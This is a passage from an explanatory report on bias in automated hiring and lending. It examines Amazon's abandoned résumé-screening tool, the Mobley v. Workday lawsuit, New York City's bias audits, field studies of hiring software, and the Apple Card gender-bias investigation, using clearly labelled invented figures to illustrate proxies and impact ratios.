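No account suggests that Amazon gave the models each applicant's sex, but the models could still penalise women through proxies, such as the word "women's". How they learned to do this depends on what Amazon trained them to predict, which Dastin's report does not specify. Goodman assumed that the training data were the résumés of Amazon's existing engineers, while Gizmodo described a combination of résumés and later hiring practices.

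If the models looked for résumés that resembled past ones, a male majority among past applicants would be enough to produce the penalty. Suppose Amazon had 1,000 past résumés, 800 from men and 200 from women, and a fifth of the women's résumés contained "women's". The word would appear on 4% of past résumés. If half the people the tool found on the web were women, and they used the word at the same rate, it would appear on 10% of the new résumés. A résumé with the word would look less like the past ones, so the models would mark it down even if Amazon had treated every past applicant fairly.

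If the models instead predicted whom recruiters would pick, a male majority would not by itself explain the penalty on the word "women's". If recruiters had picked 10% of the men and 10% of the women, résumés with that word would have done as well as the others. Apart from chance, the models would learn to penalise the word only if résumés containing it had done worse in the past, whether because of prejudice or for some other reason. The usual explanation, that the tool was biased because most of the résumés came from men, is complete only if the models scored résumés by their resemblance to past ones.

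### Why neutralising a word was not enough

Suppose recruiters had picked 20% of the 800 men and 10% of the 200 women, although both groups were equally qualified. Within each sex, the words on a résumé made no difference to who was picked. A simple model weights each word by the success rate of résumés that contain it minus the success rate of those that don't, then scores each new résumé by adding up the weights of its words.

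| Word (invented figures) | Men using it | Women using it | Picked, with the word | Picked, without it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "women's" | 0 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 10.0% | 18.3% | −8.3 |
| "executed" | 450 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 19.0% | 17.0% | +2.0 |
| "volunteered" | 120 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 16.0% | 18.5% | −2.5 |

The average score is +0.75 for men and −2.17 for women, a gap of 2.92 points. If engineers set the weight of "women's" to zero, the gap falls to 1.25 points, which is still over 40% of its original size. The scores of the 160 women who never used the word stay the same.

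Amazon's models had about 50,000 terms, and many of them could have carried a little information about an applicant's sex. If a model sets all its weights together, deleting a penalized word and retraining will usually shift part of the penalty to other words associated with women.

In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) tested how far such editing can go, using résumés from eight American IT firms. They matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar skills, education and experience, then trained models to tell the two groups apart. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a randomly chosen man as more likely to be male than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing would score 0.5.

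| What they removed | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word weights | 0.85 |
| Names and contact details | Word weights | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "womens", "she" and "waitress" | Word weights | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word weights | 0.75 |
| The same as the row above | BigBird | 0.82 |

BigBird, an early language model for long documents, could use context as well as individual words. Its strongest clues to gender included "ballet" and "wellesley" (a women's college) for women, and "eagle" and "scout" for men.

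Parasurama and Sedoc then removed more and more of the most revealing terms. They could reduce the score to about 0.7 without harming a second model, which predicted whether applicants would get a callback. Removing 40,000 terms brought the score down to 0.54, but by then the second model was useless. Even 0.54 may be too low, because they did not retrain BigBird on the edited résumés, and a retrained model might have found new clues.

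Parasurama and Sedoc point out that a model that can recognise women's résumés will mark them down only if the hiring data is also biased. Their results explain why Amazon's engineers could not be sure that their edits had worked, but not how much bias was left.

### Why the case cannot show amplification

The penalty on certain words shows that they lowered a résumé's rating, but not whether the tool amplified the imbalance in its data. To tell that, we would need to compare women's share of the training résumés, or of the people Amazon had hired, with their share of the tool's recommendations. Nobody has published any of these figures, or any error rates.

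There isn't even a good substitute for the baseline. Vice reported that men made up 63% of Amazon's employees in 2014, but that figure covers every kind of job. Amazon did not disclose the gender balance of its technical staff, according to a graphic in Dastin's report. *Automating Discrimination* reports that men held between 77% and 81% of technical jobs at Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft in 2018.

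The tool may even have reduced the imbalance, despite the penalty on "women's", because the recruiters might have favoured men even more.

*Bias in Bios* (2019) tested classifiers that identify people's occupations from their biographies, and compared how often they correctly identified the women and men in each occupation. The gaps tended to favour whichever sex was in the majority. Suppose 20% of surgeons are women, and a classifier recognises 60% of the female surgeons and 80% of the male ones. Women are then about 16% of the surgeons it identifies, so the imbalance has grown. Removing explicit signs of gender from the biographies narrowed the gaps but did not end this pattern. It would help to have the equivalent figures for Amazon's tool, which are how often it recommended qualified women and qualified men.

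### What carries over to language models

Dastin's sources said Amazon's system learned from the company's past résumés. Current chatbots are trained differently, and most of the recent models in the name-based audits do not favour men. The Amazon case is therefore poor evidence of how a chatbot would treat women's applications. It is more relevant to an employer that trains a language model on its own past decisions. Such a model could learn the same kinds of proxies, and BigBird's higher score suggests it might find more of them than a list of word weights would.

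Language models can also introduce proxies when they write résumés. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several Qwen 3 models to write German résumés from 30 real job-seekers' profiles, each presented under 40 different names. They then removed the names and personal details from the résumés and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing "Beraterin" (a female consultant) to "Berater".

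A simple classifier could still reliably distinguish the résumés the models had written for male names from those for female names. The qualifications were identical, so the clues came from the models' choices among formally gender-neutral words with similar meanings. Clues to whether a name was German or Turkish were much weaker. The experiment did not test whether a screening tool would use these clues, but it means that two equally qualified people who use a chatbot to write their résumés could end up with different proxies for gender that neither chose.

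### Amazon's later hiring tools

Dastin's sources said Amazon kept a "much-watered down version" of the old tool for chores such as removing duplicate profiles. One said a new team in Edinburgh would try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity.

Amazon later returned to automated screening. ERE (2022), a recruiting news site, describes a leaked internal paper from 2021 about a tool called Automated Applicant Evaluation, which selects applicants whose résumés resemble those of high-performing employees. If most of those employees are men, the tool could recreate the earlier bias against women. According to the paper, the model was about as precise as manual screening and was "not evidencing adverse impact", meaning it did not select a protected group at a substantially lower rate. This is Amazon's own assessment, and ERE gives no selection rates to support it. ERE also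 calls the abandoned tool an earlier version of this one but does not show that they shared any models or data.

In an undated account of its hiring, Amazon says that machine learning advances some candidates for certain roles without a recruiter's review, while recruiters review all other résumés. It says it monitors outcomes by gender and race and that successful candidates "tend to be more diverse" when it uses the tool, but it publishes no figures for either claim. In a more recent account, Amazon reports that candidates who reach an interview through its matching technology are 24% more likely to get a positive result from their first round, again without a breakdown by sex. Amazon now also sells screening to other employers. CGTN (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company introduced Connect Talent, which interviews applicants and writes notes for recruiters.

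Amazon does not mention the abandoned tool in either of its accounts, and no former member of the team appears to have described it publicly under their own name.

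## What the record of hiring systems in use shows

The public record on the hiring systems employers use today consists mostly of court papers, audit summaries and a few field studies. It is only a little better than the record on Amazon's abandoned tool, for which nobody has published selection rates.

A court complaint sets out what one side says happened. The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, which Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, describes as a legal "So what?" The motion argues that even if everything in the complaint is true, the law offers no remedy. The judge assumes the allegations are true when ruling on the motion, so a denial doesn't establish that they are. The court process tests the facts later, when the two sides exchange documents and data (a stage called discovery) and a judge or jury weighs the evidence. An independent audit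 can also test them, if the auditor has suitable data and somebody publishes the results.

### The allegations against Workday

The most closely watched case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that employers use to manage hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023 under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

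Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's screening features, and that all of them rejected him, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). Some rejections arrived within an hour or outside business hours, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. His résumé lists Morehouse, one of the historically Black colleges that led models to infer race in an earlier test. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that he and the other plaintiffs argue that listing Morehouse could have revealed his race.

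The complaint also alleges that one tool learns only from a company's current employees and so favours applicants who resemble them, and that it detects when an employer disfavours a protected group and then recommends fewer people from that group. Workday disputes that its tools work this way. Even if the allegations are true, a tool could do all this without amplifying an employer's bias.

A hundred rejections can't by themselves show whether race or age mattered, because job applications usually fail. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who put the 2024 totals at more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time. If the chance were 2%, about one in eight would be. People who send 100 applications are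 also likely to have had few offers. To tell whether race or age mattered, we would need to know what happened to similar applicants who were younger or White.

### Which tools are at issue

The case now covers several tools, and most of them are probably not chatbots reading résumés.

Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The court's order describes it only as artificial intelligence, so it is unclear whether it uses a language model. Workday Assessment Connector allegedly learns from current employees. Workday's lawyers told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI features, but offered no evidence for this at the time.

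*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that Workday gained two more tools when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Spotlight helps recruiters review candidates, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs. Workday argued that applicants graded by HiredScore's features did not belong in the case because HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms. In July 2025, Judge Rita Lin included them for the time being.

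Spotlight is the only tool Workday has publicly tied to a large language model. In a release note, Workday (2026) announced that from August 7, 2026, a language model could check each required qualification against a candidate's résumé. Candidates who meet all the basic qualifications receive an A or a B, and the rest receive a C or a D. Employers that don't ask for this version keep the older algorithm.

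The age claims cover applications since September 2020, and Spotlight's language-model grading did not exist for almost all of that period. We may therefore learn little from the case about the models in the name-based audits, whatever the outcome.

### What the court has decided

| Date | Ruling |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Dismissed the first complaint but let Mobley amend it |
| July 2024 | Allowed the disparate-impact claims and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination |
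| May 2025 | Gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to bring age claims together |
| March 2026 | Held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law |
| June 2026 | Allowed claims under California law and one applicant's disability claim |
| July 2026 | Refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal on the age-law question |

No court has decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. At the stage the case had reached in July 2024, Mobley needed only to support a "plausible inference" that the software was rejecting him for something other than his qualifications. Lin reasoned that the number and timing of his rejections, together with his allegations about biased training data, supported that inference.

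In May 2025, the court approved a collective action under the federal age law, which is a shared lawsuit that people join by signing up. The court asked only whether Mobley had made substantial allegations that a common policy, in this case Workday's AI recommendations, affected the applicants. According to the order, the "sole consequence" of approval is a notice inviting people to join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) rightly says that Mobley had to clear only a "low bar", but its headline wrongly calls the case a class action, as does the title of Pinto Brown PLLC's *Federal Court Grants Class Certification in Workday AI Case*. A class action can include people who never sign up, and the plaintiffs did not ask the court to certify one until September 14, 2026.

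The June 2026 ruling also decided questions of law, not fact. Workday argued that California's discrimination law could not protect applicants who live elsewhere. Lin allowed the claims because the plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim and a claim about Workday's own hiring because the plaintiffs had added both without permission. Workday told HR Dive that the suit's claims are false, that its tools assess only job qualifications, and that its customers control their own hiring.

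### The missing evidence

To win on disparate impact, the plaintiffs must first prove that Workday's tools caused a significant disparity. In two filings on November 10, 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse the class action and break up the age-discrimination collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026).

Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of these people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained doesn't include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. If Workday is right, the plaintiffs don't yet have the statistics they need for the age claim.

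Workday also makes a weaker argument by pointing out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look much the same whether or not the software had any effect.

A better test would compare all applicants at both kinds of employer.

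| Invented figures | Younger applicants interviewed | Older applicants interviewed | Older rate ÷ younger rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers without the feature | 10% | 8% | 0.80 |
| Employers with the feature | 10% | 6% | 0.60 |

If the employers and applicants were otherwise similar, these figures would show that the software amplified the disparity in human decisions. If the ratio had instead risen to 0.90, the software would have reduced the disparity, though older applicants would still have done worse.

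The necessary data exists but is scattered. Employers hold the applications, and the court suggested in its May 2025 order that graduation years could often stand in for age. But in May 2026, a magistrate judge declined to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain it from them on demand. Maatman and colleagues report that some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

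The same judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias-testing data confidential because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. (PYMNTS, summarising another law firm's account, says Workday did have to produce the historical data behind the tests.) Workday does have to hand over records on the make-up of its workforce, because it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

The plaintiffs' lawyers have caused some of the delay. In January 2026, a week before a deadline, they asked for six more months and blamed Workday for late or incomplete documents. Judge Lin said the evidence indicated that they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

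Lin is due to hear both of the November disputes on March 9, 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to pursue their age claims individually, but that would not mean the software treated them fairly.

*Kistler v. Eightfold*, a proposed class action filed in January 2026, relies on consumer-reporting law instead. The applicants argue that Eightfold's scores are like credit reports, so people should be able to see them and correct mistakes. They could win without proving that any score was biased, but access to the scores might help applicants in later discrimination cases.

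### New York City's bias audits

New York City has tried to make employers publish evidence without a lawsuit. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers employers that use an automated tool to substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. They must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

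The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 225 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the impact ratio for women is 22.5/30 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of a pass or fail, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants in place of the selection rate.

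Local Law 144 doesn't set a passing mark. Many people use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 federal guidelines that treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The women in the example would need a selection rate of at least 24% to meet it.

Like a callback gap, the ratio depends heavily on how selective the tool is. If the tool passes 90% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.89, which meets the rule even though it rejects women twice as often. If it passes 4% of men and 3% of women, the ratio is 0.75, which fails, although the gap is only one percentage point, or one person if 100 men and 100 women apply.

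Like any comparison of real applicants, an impact ratio can't show whether a tool treats equally qualified people differently. It also doesn't show whether the tool amplifies human bias. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75 may have had a ratio of 0.60 when recruiters read every résumé, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish the earlier figure.

#### What employers and vendors publish

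Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* summarizes one such analysis. Secretariat, an outside firm, examined the grades that Spotlight gave to applicants for Workday's own jobs in the New York area between September 2025 and February 2026, and found "no evidence of disparate impact".

This is direct evidence about one of the tools in the *Mobley* case, and it favours Workday. But the summary mentions data on gender and race, not age, so it doesn't appear to test the claims of the 15,000 people in the collective. The bias test covers only the five job types with the most applications, and only those with enough applicants from each group. It also ended before the language-model version of Spotlight became available. Workday warns that results may differ for other employers. Because its other bias tests remain confidential, outsiders can't tell whether this one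 is typical.

Most employers seem to publish no audit reports. In the 2024 study *Null Compliance* by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 reports. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer can decide that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough to be covered, and outsiders can't easily check. Employers with poor ratios have the most reason to decide this, so the published audits probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

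The city can impose penalties of up to $1,500 a day per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but it has done little to find violations. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible agency had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

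Other rules affect what the public will learn. In Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. Federal investigators are therefore less likely to collect the data that would reveal a disparity, although private cases such as Mobley's can continue. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions, but not to publish selection rates. Colorado's 2024 AI law, as first passed, would have required employers to assess such tools every year and report any discrimination they found to the attorney general, but legislators postponed it in 2025. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills. This may make employers more careful about what they buy, but it doesn't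 require them to disclose anything.

### Whether human reviewers correct the software

Workday's defence depends partly on employers making the final decision. Human review would protect applicants only if recruiters noticed and resisted biased recommendations.

Wilson and colleagues tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a 2025 experiment with a simulated AI recommender. Participants chose candidates for 16 high- and low-status occupations across 1,526 hiring scenarios. The résumés were matched for quality, and names and affinity group memberships signalled whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations that either treated the groups equally or favoured one.

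People who had no recommendations, or neutral ones, chose candidates from each group at equal rates, so the biased recommendations explain why people who received them favoured one group up to 90% of the time. In some conditions, the recommendations affected even participants who considered them poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations between race and status beforehand made people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit stereotypes.

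Whether these reviewers amplified bias again depends on the baseline. The imbalance was far larger than in their unaided choices. Against a recommender that always favoured one group, 90% would be a slight reduction, so in practice the reviewers passed most of the bias on.

The participants were not recruiters filling real jobs, and they had little reason to disagree with the AI because the résumés were equally good. A manager who has to work with the person hired may take more care. Still, the experiment gives good reason not to assume that having a person make the final decision removes a bias introduced earlier.

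### Results from real workplaces

Field studies can compare software with the human decisions it replaced, and several have had favourable results. Most of them predate large language models.

In one of the earliest studies of a hiring system in use, published in 2008, Autor and Scarborough examined a national retail chain that replaced informal screening with a computerised job test across 1,363 stores. The test had no measurable effect on minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on average. People hired with the test stayed about 10% longer. An audit of the test scores alone would have found the racial gap but not shown whether hiring had become less equal.

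Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* describes a field experiment in which a company used a machine-learning model to screen résumés for software engineering jobs. Candidates the model chose but human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and receive an offer, and they were more productive once hired. The model tended to favour people without the usual credentials, such as a degree from an elite college or a referral from an employee.

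This result may seem surprising, because the model had learned from the company's past hiring. Cowgill attributes it to inconsistency among the human screeners. They sometimes let an unconventional candidate through, and the model could learn from how well those candidates did in interviews. If the screeners had excluded such people every time, there would have been no interview results for the model to learn from. So a model trained on biased decisions can reduce the bias, but only if the data includes enough exceptions and the model learns from later results as well as the screeners' choices.

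The design of the software also matters. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman used a large company's past applications to compare ways of choosing people to interview. A conventional model, which picked the applicants most like those who had succeeded before, improved the quality of those selected but chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the company's recruiters had. Another model raised the scores of applicants whose quality was harder to predict, to gather more data on groups the company had rarely interviewed. It improved quality and increased diversity. Both models were tested in simulations on real records and did not affect any hiring decisions.

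The largest recent experiment tested interviews, not résumé screening. In 2025, Jabarian and Henkel worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Applicants interviewed by the AI received 12% more job offers, were 18% more likely to start work and were 17% more likely to still be in the job after 30 days. They also reported gender discrimination about half as often. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, so the experiment shows that an AI interviewer can help applicants get jobs, but it did not test whether an AI would choose fairly among them.

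## What the Apple Card complaints show

A state regulator examined the data behind the best-known complaint of bias in automated lending, which concerned the Apple Card. Nobody outside Amazon has done the same for its recruiting tool. Apple launched the credit card in August 2019. The bank Goldman Sachs issued it and handled the underwriting, deciding who could have a card, how much they could borrow and at what price.

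### The complaints and the replies

On November 7, 2019, David Heinemeier Hansson, a prominent software developer, began posting on Twitter that Apple's "black box algorithm" had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses generally jointly own what they acquire during the marriage. She also had the higher credit score, according to *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (Telford, 2019). Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was 10 times his wife's, although they had no separate assets or accounts. Dozens of other people described similar experiences.

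Hansson's wife, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019), gave her own account a few days later in *About the Apple Card*. She wrote that she had held credit in the US for far longer than her husband, had never paid late and had no debts. Apple Card representatives had told her, "It's just the algorithm." A manager who knew about the tweets then raised her limit to match her husband's, without any real explanation.

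Goldman replied that it assessed each applicant separately, based on income, credit scores, debts and how the person had managed them. Two family members could therefore receive very different decisions, but never because of "factors like gender", according to the statement in MacRumors' *Regulators Looking Into Claims of Gender Discrimination in Apple Card Credit Decisions* (2019). In a second statement, reported by Gizmodo, Goldman said many customers with surprisingly low limits had been using extra cards on a spouse's account, which can leave a person with little credit history of their own.

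RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) likens Hansson's comparison to an audit of the algorithm, but nobody had matched the Hanssons' credit files, as a correspondence audit would. Couples in which the wife received the higher limit also had less reason to complain on Twitter. *The Apple Card's Algorithm Goes Both Ways on Women's Credit Limits* (Wieczner and Morris, 2019), for example, reports that Wieczner's limit was $20,000 and her husband's was $7,500, although their credit scores were almost identical.

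An unbiased lender could still attract many such complaints. Suppose 100,000 couples apply, and in one of every 1,000 couples, one spouse gets a limit at least ten times the other's. If husbands and wives are equally likely to get the larger limit, about 50 husbands could truthfully report getting at least ten times as much as their wives.

### What the New York investigation did

The New York State Department of Financial Services announced an investigation two days after Hansson's first post and published its findings 16 months later in its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). The Department reviewed several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman and Apple, met representatives of both companies, and interviewed witnesses and applicants who had complained.

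To test for disparate treatment, the New York State Department of Financial Services looked for evidence that Goldman had deliberately judged women and men by different standards, such as a policy of giving women lower limits. It found none. To test for disparate impact, it analysed underwriting data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. Because the data stopped there, the publicity and the limit increases Goldman made in response could not affect the result.

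The Department used regression analysis, which estimates how much an outcome differs between groups when other factors are equal. It did not publish its equation, but a simple one for credit limits would be

limit = *a* + *b* × (credit score) + *c* × (income) + *d* × (debt) + *g* × (woman),

where "woman" is 1 for women and 0 for men. A clearly negative *g* would mean that women received lower limits than men with the same score, income and debt. The Department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair lending law.

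The Department also asked Goldman to explain its decision about each person who had submitted a discrimination complaint to the Department. Goldman could identify the factors behind every decision, such as income, credit score, debts or missed payments. None was an unlawful basis for a decision, and the decisions appeared to follow the bank's policy.

This dataset is much stronger evidence than the tweets because it is large enough that it could reveal even a small difference in approval rates between men and women. If half the applicants were women and Goldman approved half of all applications, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points.

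However, the Department published no figures from the regression, so outsiders can't tell how similar the outcomes were or which characteristics the regression controlled for. Its report also doesn't make clear whether the outcomes included credit limits, which Hansson had complained about, or only approvals.

The report also doesn't explain how the Department identified applicants' sex, which Goldman says it never collected. Regulators often estimate sex from first names. If the Department did this for equal numbers of women and men and misclassified 5% of each, any real gap would appear about 10% smaller. That could hide a slight gap but not a large one.

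### Two spouses under one rule

According to the Department, many people wrongly believe that spouses who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms. In the couples who complained, the spouses typically had different credit scores and borrowing histories. Only one spouse might be named on the mortgage, or one might have several cards and the other only one. Lenders generally treat a longer and more varied record of repayment as a sign that someone will repay.

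Many couples share a card by making one spouse an authorised user, who can spend on the account but is generally not liable for its debts. Lenders may give authorised-user status less weight than an account in the person's own name. The Apple Card did not allow authorised users at the time, so spouses who might otherwise have shared one limit had to apply separately and could see how differently Goldman rated them.

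Suppose a lender sets each applicant's credit limit at 5% of reported income, plus $2,000 for every loan or card in the applicant's own name and $500 for every card on which the applicant is an authorised user. Anna and Ben are married and own all their savings jointly.

| Invented figures | Ben | Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Joint savings | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Credit score | 800 | 800 |
| Reported income | $160,000 | $40,000 |
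| Loans and cards in own name | 4 | 1 |
| Cards as authorised user | 0 | 2 |
| Credit limit | $16,000 | $5,000 |

The rule does not use sex, marital status or savings, yet Ben's limit is more than three times Anna's. If they swapped incomes and credit files, they would swap limits too. If each reported the household's full income of $200,000, Ben would get $18,000 and Anna $13,000. If the mortgage and car loan were also in both names instead of only Ben's, Anna's limit would rise to $17,000.

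(The Apple Card application did ask for "all sources of income", including a spouse's, but some applicants may have entered only their own.)

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a lender that considers credit history must also consider, when available, the history of accounts that both spouses are permitted to use, though it doesn't necessarily have to give those accounts full weight. The Department, quoted by Pixel Envy, took the view that lenders need not treat authorised users the same as account holders. The Department did not publish how much weight Goldman gave to shared accounts.

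It did not publish the reasons for the Hanssons' different limits either. Jamie Hansson's long record and high score seem to make a lack of credit history a less likely explanation. But she had no debts and described herself as a "homemaker" on tax returns, so she may have had few loans on file or reported a low income. Her statement doesn't make clear which accounts were in her own name.

### What a comparison of equals leaves out

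Suppose the husband has Ben's income and credit file and the wife has Anna's in 70% of couples, and the reverse is true in the other 30%. The average limit is then $12,700 for husbands and $8,300 for wives, about 35% less. A regression that held incomes and accounts equal would still show no difference between women and men, because the rule gives the same limit to anyone with the same file.

Both results would be correct. The regression shows that the lender applies one rule to everyone, and the averages show that the rule gives women lower limits on average. Whether this is a disparate impact in the legal sense depends partly on whether the rule is justified. If people with Anna's file default more often, the lender has a reason for the lower limit. If they repay just as reliably, they get a lower limit only because of whose name is on the mortgage.

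The Department itself warned that lawful measures such as income and credit history can carry earlier discrimination into credit scores. Before Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974, women typically needed a male co-signer to borrow. The Department's more recent example is payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. They don't usually tell credit bureaus when a customer repays, but unpaid loans often appear on credit reports. Borrowers with few other options can therefore damage their credit records with these loans but seldom improve them.

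Research on card limits beyond the Apple Card suggests a modest average gap between men and women. *Decomposing Gender Differences in Bankcard Credit Limits* (Blascak and Tranfaglia, 2026) used a sample of Americans who took out mortgages alone. Men's total card limits were on average about $1,300, or 4.5%, higher than women's after controls for income, credit score and other factors, although women's were slightly higher at the median.

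#### Proxies

Goldman's statement that it did not know applicants' sex doesn't rule out proxies for sex like those in Amazon's tool. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) suggests proxies "likely" led the Apple Card's model to repeat past discrimination, but the article appeared within days of the complaints, long before anyone had analysed the data.

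The regression may not rule out proxies either. A model that never receives an applicant's sex must treat a woman and a man identically if their other inputs are the same. If the Department held every input equal, including any proxies, it was bound to find no gap. If it held only ordinary credit characteristics equal, such as income and debt, a harmful proxy among the other inputs could have shown up as a difference between women and men. The finding is more reassuring in the second case, but the report doesn't specify which inputs the Department held equal.

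In the months after the launch, Goldman briefly offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let Apple share their past purchases of Apple devices and the payment methods on file. Those it approved could borrow at most $2,500. Goldman ended the programme after finding that the data didn't make its decisions more accurate. Purchase history could in principle act as a proxy for sex or race, but the Department found no violations in this programme.

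#### One state and no earlier baseline

The Department analysed only New Yorkers, although millions of Americans applied for the card in its first few months. A similar result elsewhere is plausible if Goldman used the same model nationwide, but applicants' incomes and credit files may differ between states. The Hanssons lived in a community-property state, which New York is not, so they were presumably not in the data.

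The investigation also can't show whether the model amplified bias. That would require comparing the model's decisions with the lending data used to build it, or with human underwriters' decisions on the same applicants. The Apple Card was Goldman's first credit card, as Wieczner and Morris point out, so the bank had no card decisions of its own to learn from. Lenders sometimes buy past lending data from other companies, but the Department doesn't say which data Goldman used.

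### What is known about the model

The Department refers to an "underlying statistical model" and a "complex underwriting model" but doesn't say what type of model it was. Hansson called it a "machine-learning algorithm", in remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, but he had no inside knowledge of it. Goldman's ability to list the factors behind a decision doesn't show which type it used, because lenders can do this with a simple points system or a more complex model.

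Nothing in the record suggests that the Apple Card used a large language model, and the card launched more than three years before ChatGPT. Apple now says that Goldman considers an applicant's credit score, credit report and reported income, among other factors. Apple also lets two people share an account and combine their credit limits, and Goldman considers some credit factors for both people.

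Goldman Sachs announced in January 2026 that it would transfer the programme to Chase in about 24 months, so any future test of the card may involve a different model.

### The criticism that the Department did make

The Department criticised Goldman's transparency and customer service. Federal law required lenders to explain why they had refused credit, but not why they had set a particular limit. Goldman made new cardholders wait six months before appealing their terms, and dropped this rule after the publicity. The Department concluded that Goldman had seemed unprepared for people to be surprised by its model's decisions, and that internal launch deadlines had made the problems worse.

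The investigation found that Goldman could explain its decisions when the regulator asked, but that applicants had not received those explanations. RAND had assumed that the companies relied on an algorithm that could not produce explanations. Better explanations might not have changed any credit limits, but they could have helped applicants find mistakes in their credit reports or see that the lender had counted only one income.

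Apple later published more information about how Goldman assesses applications. In June 2020, the two companies started a programme that tells some rejected applicants how to qualify, such as by reducing their debts. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had received approval.

### The federal order of 2024

In October 2024, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau penalised Goldman over the Apple Card. The Bureau's *Consent Order* (2024) mainly concerns customers who disputed a charge, for example because they hadn't made the purchase. The Bureau found violations of the Truth in Lending Act and the Consumer Financial Protection Act, but none of the violations it listed involved discrimination between women and men.

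Between August 2019 and at least December 2021, Goldman was late in sending, or never sent, about 157,000 acknowledgements of disputes and about 145,000 letters giving the outcome. It also made hundreds of adverse reports to credit bureaus about amounts customers were still disputing. Separately, the Bureau found that Goldman had misled customers about interest-free instalments for Apple devices and about how it applied refunds.

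According to the order, Apple could seek $25 million for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused, which put pressure on Goldman to launch. Four days before the launch, Goldman's board heard that the system for handling disputes was "not fully ready".

Goldman neither admitted nor denied the findings. It had to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*. Apple paid a $25 million penalty for its part in marketing and servicing the card. The Bureau ended its order against Apple in September 2025, according to its *Apple Inc*.

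## Testing lending models for unequal outcomes

The Apple Card investigation compared women and men with equivalent credit characteristics. In a full test of a lending model, the auditor compares approval rates and prices between groups, then adjusts for factors a lender may lawfully consider, such as income and debt. The auditor also checks those factors, because a credit score may predict repayment less accurately for one group than for another. Finally, the auditor looks for another model that predicts repayment about as well with a smaller gap between groups.

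### How controls shrink a gap
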